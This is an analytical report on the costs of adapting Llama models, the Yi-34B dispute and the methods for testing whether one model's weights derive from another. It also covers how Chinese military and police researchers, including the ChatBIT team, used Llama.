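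Meta found that adding the practice questions from two mathematics tests near the end of pre-training raised the 8-billion-weight Llama 3's results by 24.0 per cent on one test and 6.4 per cent on the other. The same step made almost no difference to the 405-billion-weight model. Well-chosen data can evidently improve a small model a good deal on a narrow task.

Meta narrowed the language gap over time. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, including 28,000 added for languages other than English. About 8 per cent of its training text was multilingual, some 1.2 trillion tokens, which is nearly as much as the largest LLaMA's entire training set. But in its model card for Llama 3.1, Meta still does not list Chinese among the eight supported languages, and it strongly discourages conversation in other languages without further fine-tuning. Cheung reports that Chinese military researchers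 complained of the same shortage of Chinese data and also turned to LoRA.

### The saving in computation

The rule of six operations per weight per token comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). As a token passes forward through the network, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards to find the corrections takes about twice as much again. For the 13-billion-weight LLaMA, which Meta trained on a trillion tokens, this gives

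*6 × 13 billion × 1 trillion ≈ 7.8 × 10²² operations.*

Now suppose a developer fine-tunes that model on 100,000 records of 500 tokens each and goes through them three times. That makes 150 million tokens, and

*6 × 13 billion × 150 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations,*

or about 6,700 times less. The number of weights cancels out of the comparison, so the ratio is simply the tokens in pre-training divided by the tokens in fine-tuning.

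Meta's records fit the estimate. Touvron and colleagues report 135,168 chip-hours for this model, which works out at about 160 trillion operations per second on each A100, roughly half the chip's rated maximum. At the same speed, the imaginary fine-tuning run would take 20 chip-hours. Real projects vary widely, as these examples show:

| Adapted model | Chip-hours to adapt it | Chip-hours Meta spent on pre-training | Ratio |
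|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, from LLaMA 13B | 192 | 135,168 | about 700 |
| Estonian model, from Llama 2 7B | 1,264 | over 184,000 | about 145 |
| Clinical-notes model, from Llama 3 8B | 38.6 | 1.46 million (Llama 3.1 8B) | about 38,000 |

The ratios are rough because the projects used different chips. Vicuna's conversations were probably much longer than 500 tokens, and small teams seldom run their chips as efficiently as Meta does. The Estonian figure comes from *Teaching Llama a New Language Through Cross-Lingual Knowledge Transfer* (2024). It includes 1,184 hours of continued pre-training on 5 billion tokens, so teaching a new language took far more computing than teaching a new style of answering. *A Survey* (2024), a review of hardware and software for language models, gives the pre-training figure for Llama 2. The clinical model comes from *Information Extraction from Clinical Notes*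 (2024), whose 70-billion-weight versions took between 273.5 and 320.2 hours.

The gap is much wider for Llama 3.1 405B. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, using 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations and 30.84 million hours on H100 chips, which are newer and faster than the A100. Fine-tuning it on the same 100,000 records would take about 1/100,000 as much computation, or about 300 H100-hours. But the model is hard to fit in memory. At 16 bits, the weights alone take up 810 gigabytes, more than eleven single-A40 machines could hold, so even a short run requires a large cluster.

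These figures leave out development work beyond the final training runs and the cost of data for adaptation. Meta estimated that it used 2,048 chips for about five months to develop the first LLaMA family, or roughly 7.5 million chip-hours. The four published models account for only 1.8 million of them. Much of the rest presumably went on experiments and failed runs, which developers who download the weights don't have to repeat either. They do have to pay for data. LMSYS puts the cost of Stanford's first Alpaca at $500 for the examples and $100 for the training.

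### Who gains from the saving

The saving can decide whether a university group is able to do a project. At the price LMSYS paid per chip-hour, pre-training the 13-billion-weight LLaMA would have cost about $210,000, even if everything had worked the first time. Few academic groups have that much to spend on one model, or access to enough chips to finish in a reasonable time. A research team inside an army may face similar limits, because it has to work with its own budget and machines even though its government could easily afford the cost.

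A technology company could easily pay $210,000, but the final training run of Llama 3.1 405B would cost about $62 million at an assumed $2 per H100-hour. The run would also take eleven weeks, even on the 16,384 chips that Meta used, and a company may value that time more than the money.

The savings also matter to small states. Singapore's whole programme for national language models has a budget of S$70 million, a little over US$50 million, according to Tan (2025), *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*. That budget would not have covered training Llama's 405-billion-weight model. A large state is more likely to run short of chips or engineers than of money. Tan, a government minister, presented the programme's resulting model as grounded in the region, not as a competitor on global leaderboards.

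These savings are measured against training the same model from scratch. That makes Llama look more valuable than measuring its uplift over other free models would, because those also save their users the pre-training. Touvron and colleagues put BLOOM's training at 1.08 million A100-hours, slightly more than the 1.02 million for the largest LLaMA, so BLOOM's makers had given away just as much computation the year before. Llama's advantage over BLOOM was that its small models, which outsiders could afford to run, were capable for their size.

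### National-language models outside China

Governments and universities elsewhere have used much the same method as Cui and colleagues. In Japan, researchers built Swallow by adding Japanese tokens to Llama 2 and continuing its pre-training on mainly Japanese text. They kept Llama 2's number of layers, width and context length because the base model's architecture constrains continued pre-training, as *Continual Pre-Training for Cross-Lingual LLM Adaptation* (2024) explains. Later versions of Swallow were based on Llama 3. There is now also a 20-billion-weight version based on GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, according to *Suppressing Domain-Specific Hallucination in Construction LLMs* (2026).

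Singapore's SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, has changed its base model more often. Version 3 came in two forms, one built on an 8-billion-weight Llama and the other on Google's 9-billion-weight Gemma. In the developers' own tests, reported in *SEA-LION* (2025), the Gemma version scored 69.35 on a regional benchmark and the Llama version 61.84. In November 2025 the programme adopted Alibaba's Qwen. TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) presented this as a break with Meta, though the project's Gemma version had already outscored its Llama version. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Qwen powers AI Singapore latest LLM*, the new model runs on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory. With 32 billion weights, it can only do that in quantized form.

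Developers who switch to a new base model must repeat the training, which is the expensive part of adaptation. For version 4 of SEA-LION, AI Singapore trained a Gemma model on about 500 billion tokens and a Qwen model on about 100 billion, according to *OpenSeal* (2026), a paper on a rival Southeast Asian model. But the team could reuse its regional texts, tests and experience. Better base models have also made some steps unnecessary. AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* uses Qwen's vocabulary unchanged, whereas Cui and colleagues had to build their own.

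Other developers were moving in the same direction. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond DeepSeek* that Qwen overtook Llama in September 2025 as the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing weights. That month, 63 per cent of new derivatives on the site were built on Chinese models. Singapore has not committed to Chinese models, though. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes two models built on Nvidia's Nemotron. Nvidia had made some earlier Nemotrons from Llama 3.1, but it pre-trained the ones used here itself.

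## Copied design or copied weights: the Yi-34B dispute and how to tell

The teams behind Swallow and SEA-LION name the models they started from. Disputes arise when a company presents a model as its own work and outsiders find traces of Llama in it. The best-known case is Yi-34B, a Chinese and English model with 34 billion weights. It comes from 01.AI, a Beijing start-up that the investor and technologist Kai-Fu Lee founded in 2023.

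### Two renamed tensors

01.AI released Yi-34B in early November 2023, and the model soon led a ranking of open models. Within days, a developer with the username ehartford wrote to the company on Hugging Face that Yi "uses exactly Llama's architecture except for two tensors renamed". These two tensors, or arrays of numbers, hold scaling factors that each layer applies to its inputs. 01.AI had changed only their labels, from "input_layernorm" and "post_attention_layernorm" in Llama's code to "ln1" and "ln2" in Yi's.

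Hartford thanked 01.AI for an "excellent model" and asked the company to restore the usual labels so that software written for Llama would run Yi unchanged. Some others in the thread suspected the company of hiding Llama's role to avoid Meta's licence. They never agreed on whether that licence covers a design or only Meta's weights and code.

On 14 November Richard Lin, 01.AI's open source director, apologised in the thread. He said the team had renamed parts of the code during training experiments and forgotten to change them back, and he promised to restore Llama's names. The company told Chinese outlets that its design was based on the proven structure of GPT, TechNode reported. It also denied intending to hide the model's source, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech unicorn 01.AI admits ‘oversight’ in changing name of AI model*, but the newspaper's headline described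 Yi as "built on Meta Platforms' Llama system".

01.AI has maintained throughout that Yi contains none of Llama's weights. Its technical report, *Yi* (2024), describes training the model from scratch on 3.1 trillion tokens and acknowledges that the code is based on LLaMA's implementation.

The New York Times covered the dispute on 21 February 2024, shortly before that report came out. The version in The Japan Times (2024) said that some of Yi's technology came from LLaMA and that Lee's company then "built on Meta's technology, training its system with new data". Most readers would take this to mean that 01.AI had downloaded Meta's model and trained it further. The article used Yi to introduce a much larger claim about China's "newfound reliance" on American systems, primarily LLaMA. Slashdot's *China's Rush To Dominate AI Comes With a Twist* reproduces that claim.

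EleutherAI, a research group that trains and releases its own open models, replied that the newspaper had misread the Hugging Face thread. Hartford had asked for two labels to match, a routine request when developers want software to work together. EleutherAI argued that all modern language models use the same building blocks, that Meta had invented none of those in Llama 2, and that 01.AI had itself done the hard part, the data and the training.

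### Where Llama's design came from

Llama and Yi are both Transformers. Google researchers published that design in 2017, and nearly all language models now use it. A Transformer's layers alternate between two steps. In attention, each token gathers information from earlier tokens, and in the feed-forward step the network processes each token separately. Llama 2 differs from the 2017 version in a handful of ways:

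| Element | What it does | First publication |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-normalization | Rescales the numbers going into each step instead of those coming out, which makes training more stable | The 2017 team used it but described it inconsistently; several groups later proposed it, one of them from Chinese universities and Microsoft Research Asia |
| RMSNorm | Does the rescaling, by dividing a list of numbers by its root mean square | Zhang and Sennrich, 2019 |
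| SwiGLU | In the feed-forward step, computes two lists of numbers and uses one to scale the other | Shazeer at Google, 2020 |
| Rotary position embeddings (RoPE) | Rotate pairs of numbers by an angle that depends on a token's position, so that attention can use the distance between tokens | Su and colleagues at Zhuiyi Technology, a Chinese company, 2021 |
| Grouped-query attention | Lets several parts of the attention step share stored data, which saves memory | Google Research, May 2023 |

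EleutherAI concludes that Llama 2 "did not give 01.AI access to any previously inaccessible innovation". This is correct for the architecture, because others, including a Chinese company in one case, had published all five items before Meta used them.

Grouped-query attention is the hardest part of Yi's design to attribute. Google's paper on it was only two months old when Meta released Llama 2, and EleutherAI accepts that Llama 2 helped to make the technique standard. A developer could have learned about it from the paper, but might have hesitated to risk an expensive training run on it without Meta's example. 01.AI went further than Meta by using it in both of its models, while Llama 2 used it only in the 70-billion-weight version. Yi-34B has 56 attention heads (the parallel parts of the attention step) that share 8 sets of stored data, so it stores one-seventh as much per token as it would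 without sharing.

Yi contains one idea from Meta, which EleutherAI's list leaves out because it isn't part of Llama 2. 01.AI changed a setting in the rotary embeddings to let the model handle long documents. In its report, 01.AI credits the method to Xiong and colleagues, a team at Meta whose paper appeared in September 2023, only weeks before Yi. 01.AI could take the idea from the paper, so it did not need Meta to release any weights.

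EleutherAI's argument about data is weaker. Meta did disclose almost nothing about the text it used for Llama 2, as EleutherAI points out, but the first LLaMA paper gave much more detail. It describes running web pages through a filtering tool called CCNet, then using a small model to pick out pages like those that Wikipedia cites. 01.AI's process also begins with CCNet and includes a small model that favours pages resembling Wikipedia. The company added many filters of its own, particularly for Chinese text, and may have learned the shared steps from somebody else. Still, the first LLaMA paper gave other developers a starting method for preparing data.

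### What a shared design is worth

A developer who adopts Llama's design gets a large stock of free software, which by late 2023 included tools to fine-tune, compress and run Llama models. A user called chargoddard published a copy of Yi-34B with Llama's labels that loads in the standard Llama code. Hartford argued to 01.AI that compatible labels would bring more fine-tuned versions and wider adoption. Meta benefits too, since every compatible model strengthens Llama's position as the standard.

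The published settings are also useful. These are the figures from the two companies' papers:

| | LLaMA, 6.7 billion | Yi-6B | LLaMA, 32.5 billion | Yi-34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 4,096 | 4,096 | 6,656 | 7,168 |
| Layers | 32 | 32 | 60 | 60 |
| Attention heads | 32 | 32 | 52 | 56 |
| Highest learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.00015 | 0.00015 |
| Training tokens (trillions) | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 3.1 |

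The learning rate controls how far the weights move at each training step. Training can collapse if the rate is too high and wastes much of the computation if it is too low. The rate doesn't affect whether Llama's tools can run the finished model, so compatibility can't explain why the rates match. 01.AI most likely started from Meta's numbers, though it did run what it calls extensive preliminary experiments on the architecture and ended up close to Meta's choices.

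One item in 01.AI's report makes the two designs look more different than they are. The report lists, as a change to Llama, a reduction in the size of the feed-forward step from 4 times the model's width to 8/3 times, but Touvron and colleagues had already made that reduction in Llama.

01.AI has publicly thanked the Transformer and Llama communities for reducing the effort of building a model from scratch. That seems a fair description. The design and settings saved it some trial and error, but they did not save it the pre-training. By the rule of six operations per weight per token, Yi-34B took

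*6 × 34 billion × 3.1 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²³ operations,*

about 15 per cent more than the largest LLaMA.

### Comparing the weights

All of this assumes that 01.AI told the truth about its training. The quickest check is to compare the models' widths in the table above. Yi-34B is 7,168 numbers wide, and none of the Llama models that Meta had released by November 2023 had that width, so Meta's matrices would not fit into it. This is strong evidence that 01.AI did not copy Meta's weights, but it is not proof, because developers can enlarge a trained model. Yi-6B is harder to judge because it has the same width and depth as the smallest LLaMA.

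Anyone who has both models' weights can compare them directly. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only a little, so a derivative's weights stay very close to its parent's, while two models that started from different random numbers have almost nothing in common. However, someone could hide copying from a plain comparison by shuffling the units inside a layer, because their order is arbitrary and changing it doesn't affect the model's output.

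Researchers have therefore designed fingerprints, summaries of a model's weights that stay nearly the same when the weights are reordered or trained further. One of them, HuRef, multiplies certain matrices so that a reordering cancels out. A simpler one, from *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), measures how widely the attention weights are spread in each layer and compares the pattern across all layers with another model's.

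Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, ran these two and a third method, AWM, on dozens of pairs of open models. AWM matches up the layers of two models and measures how similar their attention weights are. A score of 1 means a perfect match:

| Pair | AWM | HuRef | Spread of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and Meta's instruction-tuned version | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
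| Llama 3.1 8B and Tulu 3, another developer's derivative | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Llama 2 7B and Yi-6B | 0.007 | 0.066 | 0.890 |
| Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek LLM 7B | 0.008 | 0.385 | 0.956 |
| Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B | 0.012 | not applicable | 0.984 |

On the first two measures, Yi-6B scores very differently from a derivative of Llama 2. The last row, for comparison, shows two models that Meta trained separately with the same methods. They share a design but not weights, and AWM scores them almost as low as Yi. Chen and colleagues did not test Yi-34B or compare Yi with the first LLaMA, so their result supports 01.AI's account but does not rule out every alternative.

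The right-hand column shows how easily a fingerprint could lead to a false report of copying. Unrelated models often have similarity scores as high as 0.89 or 0.96 on this measure, while genuine derivatives score at least 0.997. The method works well with the threshold in the right place, but a score means very little without unrelated pairs for comparison.

### Testing for independence

A statistical test avoids much of this guesswork by calculating a p-value, the probability of the observed similarity if the two models had started from separate random weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test, based on the arbitrary order of the units in each layer. If two models are unrelated, unit 17 in one is no more likely to match unit 17 in the other than to match any other unit. The test pairs each unit in a layer of one model with a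 similar unit in the other, then checks whether the pairs follow the original numbering. In a derivative, the pairs follow it because fine-tuning doesn't reorder the units. The test then combines the results from all the layers into one p-value.

The Stanford team tried several versions of the test on 21 public models that share the design of the 7-billion-weight Llama: six that different developers had trained from scratch, and derivatives of those six. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and the tests identified all of them. A more robust version, which works even when units have been shuffled, gave a result below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for every related pair. Results for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, as expected for unrelated models. An auditor using the common cut-off of 0.05 would therefore wrongly flag about seven of those 141 pairs, but a cut-off of one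 in a billion would almost certainly flag none of them and still catch every related pair.

Some of the individual results bear directly on what "built on Llama" means:

- Llama 2 7B is independent of the first LLaMA. Meta kept most of the design but started again from random weights.
- Vicuna version 1.1, made from the first LLaMA, is independent of Llama 2, while version 1.5, made from Llama 2, is not.
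- Llemma, a mathematics model, is still recognisably a derivative of Llama 2 after training on 750 billion more tokens, over a third as many as Meta used.
- Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Llama 2 70B.

Zhu and colleagues also trained two models on the same data from different random starting weights, and the test did not link them. Their definition also counts a model trained on another's outputs as independent. The test therefore detects reused weights but not a shared design or distillation, so it can make the distinction needed in the Yi dispute.

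Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, start from the embedding table, which holds a row of *n* numbers for each token in the vocabulary. (Goldstein works partly at EleutherAI.) Their test finds the rotation that best lines up the two models' tables, using only tokens that both vocabularies contain. It then scores how close that rotation is to a simple reordering of the columns. The score *c* can be at most *n*, and the p-value follows from

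*ln p ≈ ln(n!) − c²/2.*

The *n!* is there because the test picks the best of *n!* possible orderings, which makes a lucky match more likely.

One of their experiments is relevant to Yi, which has its own vocabulary of 64,000 tokens. They took a small Qwen model with *n* = 896, threw away its embedding table and retrained it with a different vocabulary. After 1.64 billion tokens, the new table was still poorly trained and the test did not detect the model's origin, because *c* was 94.5 and *c²/2* (about 4,465) was less than ln(896!) (about 5,199). After 12 billion tokens, the table was better trained and the test detected the origin, with *c* at 325.9 and a p-value of about 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁰.

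On LeaFBench, a collection of models with known origins, this test made no errors. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, HuRef detected 94.3 per cent of the derivatives and the spread-of-weights fingerprint detected 99.2 per cent. Zhang and Goldstein also traced the two smallest Llama 3.2 models to Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had cut down to make them.

These tests mostly work against developers who aren't trying very hard to hide. A determined developer could disguise the weights in ways that some of the methods miss, and Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that certain combinations of changes might escape theirs. Crude disguises tend to damage the model, though. When they added random noise as large as the values in the embedding table of Llama 3.2 3B, the model's score on the MMLU exam fell from 54.1 to 26.0 per cent, roughly what guessing would get, and it could still be identified with their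 test. Their method can show that two models are related, but not the order of descent in a family of models.

### When only the outputs are available

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a way to test whether one model was derived from another when outsiders can reach them only through an API. The test sends the same random prompts to the suspect model and its supposed parent and counts how often both choose the same next token. It also counts how often the suspect agrees with each of a set of unrelated models. If the suspect agrees with the supposed parent significantly more often than with any of the unrelated models, the test classifies it as a derivative.

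The method was tested on two collections with over 600 models in total. It found 80 to 90 per cent of the derivatives, and 90 to 95 per cent of the models it flagged were derivatives. Up to one flagged model in ten was therefore wrongly identified, which is too many to support a lawsuit or a front-page story without other evidence. The largest models tested had 4 billion weights, far fewer than Yi-34B.

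Outputs are a poor guide to whether a model's weights were copied, partly because unrelated models learn from much the same text. Zhu and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B's predictions were closer to those of the first LLaMA, an independent model, than to those of Code Llama, its own derivative. Distillation also makes models' outputs more alike. Outsiders can't send prompts to a system on an army's closed network, so they may have no outputs to test from secret military models.

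### Which claims about "built on Llama" hold up

Vicuna, the Chinese-LLaMA models and Miqu were all built from Llama's weights. The first two projects named their base model, and Miqu's can be identified from its weights.

The New York Times was right that some of Yi-34B's technology came from Llama, since 01.AI adapted Llama's code and probably its settings. The newspaper's next sentence, about building on Meta's technology by training with new data, gave the wrong impression. 01.AI says it trained a new set of weights, and the evidence from Yi's dimensions and from its smaller sibling is consistent with that. But EleutherAI goes too far in concluding that Yi is no more built on Llama 2 than on models such as PaLM. 01.AI could copy published ideas from PaLM, whose weights Google had not released, but it used Llama's actual code and tools.

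Yi is also weak support for the newspaper's larger claim that China relied on American models. A later New York Times article, which The Star ran as *China is spending billions to become an AI superpower* (2025), describes Chinese programmers turning mostly to Meta's model after OpenAI cut off access in July 2024. Only figures on which models people used could confirm this. A list of Chinese models with Llama's architecture would not show how many of them contain Llama's weights.

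The distinction also affects what Meta could have prevented by withholding Llama's weights. Nobody could have made Vicuna or Miqu in the form they took, but 01.AI could still have trained Yi from the published design. It would have had fewer ready-made tools, because programmers wrote many of them for people who had downloaded Llama.

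## What Chinese military researchers did with Llama

ChatBIT's makers, unlike Yi's, describe their model as a derivative of Llama. They presented it, a military question-answering model, in June 2024 in *National Defense Technology*, a journal of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT). Reuters and the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, published articles about it on 1 November. Some coverage credited ChatBIT with far more than its makers had claimed.

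### The ChatBIT paper

The team built ChatBIT for open-source intelligence, the analysis of public material such as news reports, websites and social media posts. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) explain in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* that existing language models invent too much for military analysts to use their answers directly. To reduce the problem, they collected about 100,000 dialogue records online and fine-tuned the 13-billion-weight LLaMA on them. That would take only about 20 chip-hours by the earlier estimate, which assumed 500 tokens per record. Cheung, who wrote the Jamestown article, cites the paper when discussing low-rank adaptation, so the team probably used that method.

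Three of the six authors, including Zhang, work at the Beijing Institute of Technology, and the "BIT" in ChatBIT probably comes from its initials. One works at Minzu University of China. The other two, Geng Guotong and Li Weiwei, are at the Academy of Military Science (AMS), the PLA's leading research body. A Beijing natural science fund supported the project. ChatBIT looks more like a university project with military partners than the work of "researchers from AMS", to whom Cheung attributes it. The PLA was still interested in the work, since two of its own researchers co-authored the paper.

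Zhang and colleagues compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B on questions of military knowledge. ChatBIT scored higher on all four automatic metrics they used, by 2.39 points on BLEU, 3.21 on ROUGE-1, 2.26 on ROUGE-2 and 1.59 on ROUGE-L. They conclude that ChatBIT gives more accurate and reliable information on military subjects.

The only other model in the abstract is Vicuna, which is also derived from Llama. The comparison can therefore indicate what the military records added, but not what Llama contributed. To measure Llama's contribution, the team would have had to fine-tune a different base model on the same records.

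### What BLEU and ROUGE measure

Researchers designed BLEU to grade machine translations and ROUGE to grade summaries. Both count the words that a model's answer shares with a reference answer.

ROUGE-1 is the percentage of words in the reference that also occur in the model's answer. ROUGE-2 is the same percentage for pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Many versions also take into account how much of the model's answer matches the reference, which makes no difference when the two texts are equally long.

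BLEU starts from the model's answer. It takes the share of single words that also occur in the reference (*p₁*), then the shares of two-, three- and four-word runs, and combines them:

*BLEU = 100 × b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼*

The factor *b* is 1 unless the answer is shorter than the reference, in which case it lowers the score.

Suppose the reference answer to a question about an imaginary laboratory is "The laboratory is in Maryland and studies materials." Two models answer as follows:

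| Answer | True? | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The laboratory is in Virginia and studies materials." | No | 50.0 | 87.5 | 71.4 | 87.5 |
| "Scientists there, in Maryland, do research on materials." | Yes | 0 | 37.5 | 14.3 | 37.5 |

The first answer puts the laboratory in the wrong state but repeats seven of the eight words. Its BLEU shares are 7/8, 5/7, 3/6 and 1/5, which multiply to 1/16, so its BLEU score is the fourth root of 1/16, or one half. The second answer is correct but scores zero because it shares no three-word run with the reference.

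These scores are therefore a poor test of whether ChatBIT fixed the problem Zhang and colleagues set out to fix. An answer with an invented location, date or weapon's range loses very few points if the rest of the sentence matches the reference. The scores are more useful for comparing translations, where a good answer can't differ too much from the reference.

The gains are also small. On ROUGE-1, 3.21 points means about three more matching words for every hundred in the reference. The abstract gives only the gains, not the scores, so a reader can't tell whether ChatBIT rose from 10 to 13 or from 60 to 63. Part of the improvement may be style. A model trained on 100,000 military dialogue records will pick up their stock phrases, and if the reference answers came from the same collection, those phrases would raise its score. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT conversations, which are quite different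 in style.

Cheung describes two sample answers from the paper. When asked about the United States Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT described the laboratory's work on AI, cybersecurity and drones accurately and in detail, while Vicuna got the answer wrong. When asked to explain a Chinese concept for evaluating weapons, ChatBIT gave an in-depth explanation and Vicuna a superficial one. These examples are at least about content, but there are only two, and ChatBIT's developers chose them. An analyst could also have found much of the first answer on the laboratory's website.

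### Two errors in the coverage

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta’s open-source Llama model* cites the paper as claiming that ChatBIT performs at about 90 per cent of GPT-4's level, and puts the figure in the headline. The figure comes from LMSYS's comparison of Vicuna with ChatGPT and Bard. In their Reuters report, Pomfret and Pang wrote that ChatBIT had outperformed other models that were "roughly 90% as capable as OpenAI's powerful ChatGPT-4". They named the wrong OpenAI model, and Tom's Hardware then applied the figure to ChatBIT instead of the models it had outperformed.

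Zhang and colleagues claimed that their model scored two or three points higher than a chatbot that cost about $300 to train. The reading above would instead mean that a university team with 100,000 records had nearly matched the best American model of 2023.

The second error is the name of the model. Pomfret and Pang call it "Llama 2 13B" and date its release to February 2023, but Meta released the original LLaMA that month and Llama 2 in July. Zhang and colleagues name LLaMA-13B, so the Reuters story is wrong only about the name. Cheung also mistakenly describes the base as part of Llama 2, while citing Meta's paper on the first LLaMA and its training on one trillion tokens. Reuters may have noticed the problem, because the wording differs in the copy of the story in OODA Loop's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta’s Llama*, where the researchers use "an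 earlier" model.

The mix-up matters because Meta never offered the first LLaMA's weights to the general public, though it did offer Llama 2's. The ChatBIT team must have obtained the earlier weights through an approved application, from the leak, or from one of the many copies that circulated afterwards. If Meta had kept Llama 2 and every later model private, the weights that ChatBIT was built on would still have been available.

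### Whether 100,000 records is a lot

Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, told Pomfret and Pang that 100,000 records were "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. She questioned what new capabilities the team had achieved.

Pineau's arithmetic is right, but it compares a fine-tuning set with a pre-training set. At 500 tokens each, the 100,000 records come to 50 million tokens, or 1/20,000 of what Meta used to pre-train the 13-billion-weight LLaMA. ChatBIT started from Meta's weights, so it also benefits from Meta's trillion tokens. The purpose of releasing a base model is to spare other developers that pre-training. For fine-tuning, 100,000 examples is an ordinary number, and Vicuna's makers used about 70,000 conversations.

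Pineau's doubt that ChatBIT had new capabilities was better founded. Training on a hundred thousand records could give LLaMA military vocabulary and the usual form of an answer, but it probably would not improve the model's reasoning much, because reasoning depends mainly on the base model.

Meta told reporters that ChatBIT's base model was an "outdated version" and largely irrelevant, according to Tom's Hardware. "Outdated" was fair, since Meta had released several better models by November 2024. However, anyone with enough chips could apply the same method to Llama 3.1 in an afternoon or two. The age of the base model is therefore useful for judging ChatBIT, but very little can be inferred from it about what the PLA could do with Meta's newer models.

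### Other groups that used Llama

Cheung told Reuters that the papers were the first "substantial evidence" of PLA experts systematically studying open-weight models, especially Meta's, and trying to use them for military purposes. The evidence covers several organisations, but they did very different things with Llama:

| Group | Date | Llama model | What it did | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
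| ChatBIT team | June 2024 | LLaMA 13B | Fine-tuned it | 1.6 to 3.2 points ahead of Vicuna |
| AVIC, aircraft maker | October 2024 | Llama 2 | Used it in a combat simulation | Reward up about 25 to 31 per cent |
| NORINCO, arms maker | August 2024 | Llama 2 70B | Explored it for simulated forces | None reported |
| Police researchers | June and August 2024 | Not specified | Studied it for police work | None reported |
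| People's Armed Police engineers | May 2024 | LLaMA 7B | Tested it and chose a Chinese model | Usable, but weak in Chinese |
| NUDT | October 2024 | Llama 2 7B and Code Llama 7B | Named them in a patent application | None reported |
| Two AMS institutes | September and December 2024 | Several | Listed them with many other models in patent applications | None reported |

After ChatBIT, the clearest case comes from the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), a state-owned company. Its researchers wanted to train a simulated aircraft to protect itself by jamming enemy radar. In the two-level system Cheung describes, Llama 2 made the broader choices about how to jam, and a smaller program made quick adjustments as the opponent manoeuvred. The smaller program used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to raise a numerical reward. Adding Llama 2 increased that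 reward by about 25 to 31 per cent.

The researchers measured performance in a task with an opponent, which is better evidence than word overlap. But a percentage change in reward is hard to interpret, because a simulation's designers decide what earns points and where the scale starts. A rise from 100 to 125 is 25 per cent, but if every run had received 100 extra points, the same improvement would be from 200 to 225, or 12.5 per cent. The simulated radar was also only as realistic as its designers could make it, and a real opponent would change tactics after being jammed.

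The same work is probably the subject of a more dramatic story in the South China Morning Post. Chen's *J-20 designer arms electronic warfare drones with generative AI* reports that an AVIC design institute in Chengdu and Northwestern Polytechnical University had built a language model able to command drones in electronic warfare, and that in tests it made better decisions than earlier AI methods and experienced people. Chen calls it the first published research to apply large language models directly to weapons. The Decoder's *Chinese researchers experiment with LLMs to control military drones* describes the project as still in testing. It places the paper in the October 2024 *Journal of Detection & Control*, where Cheung's AVIC paper also appeared. Neither article mentions Llama, but the journal, month and subject all match. If it is the same paper, the armed drones in the headline were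 part of a simulation, and no real drone had flown.

The Decoder adds that the researchers trained their language model on combat logs, weapons inventories and other classified material, mostly in Chinese. The need to keep such material secret is a good reason to use downloadable weights instead of an API, but Chinese weights would meet that need as well as Llama 2.

The evidence about the arms maker NORINCO is thinner. Researchers at one of its institutes wanted to improve computer-generated forces, the simulated soldiers and vehicles that fight alongside or against human trainees in an exercise. These forces usually follow fixed rules, so trainees soon learn to predict them. The researchers hoped that language models could make the forces plan and adapt more like people. Their conference paper includes a diagram of a training loop for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Cheung reports the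 benefits they expected but no test results.

Police researchers proposed using Llama to extract facts from reports, summarise incidents and sort them by urgency. One of the two papers Cheung cites is about the police in Yueqing, a city in Zhejiang province. Cheung describes the benefits as "in theory" and says the techniques were still under study in places such as Yueqing, although the section heading refers to models "deployed for predictive policing". Pomfret and Pang write that Llama "had been used" for this purpose, but give no result and name no force that relied on it. The police papers are about domestic policing, so they add nothing to the evidence on the PLA, though a company worried about surveillance might care about them more.

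### A team that tested Llama and chose something else

Engineers at the university of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force separate from the PLA, needed a language model for a command system called Aiwu. The system takes spoken orders, uses the language model to identify the people, places and tasks in them, and then calls on smaller programs to find routes or look up available forces. Cui, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Aiwu Large Model+*, explain how they picked the model. (They are not the Cui, Yang and Yao who taught LLaMA Chinese.)

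The engineers installed three models on two Nvidia V100S chips to imitate a closed military network: the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and two versions of ChatGLM, a Chinese model from Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI. They also tried three larger Chinese models over the internet. They rated all six as usable for extracting names and places from an order. They found LLaMA's plans and reports good enough for reference, but criticized only LLaMA for weak Chinese. They wrote "Meta, United States" for LLaMA and "domestic" for the rest in the column on whether China could control the technology itself.

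The team chose the 6-billion-parameter ChatGLM and later moved to its third version. In a demonstration, the system responded to an imaginary earthquake by finding nearby rescue units, suggesting routes and writing a plan for getting them there.

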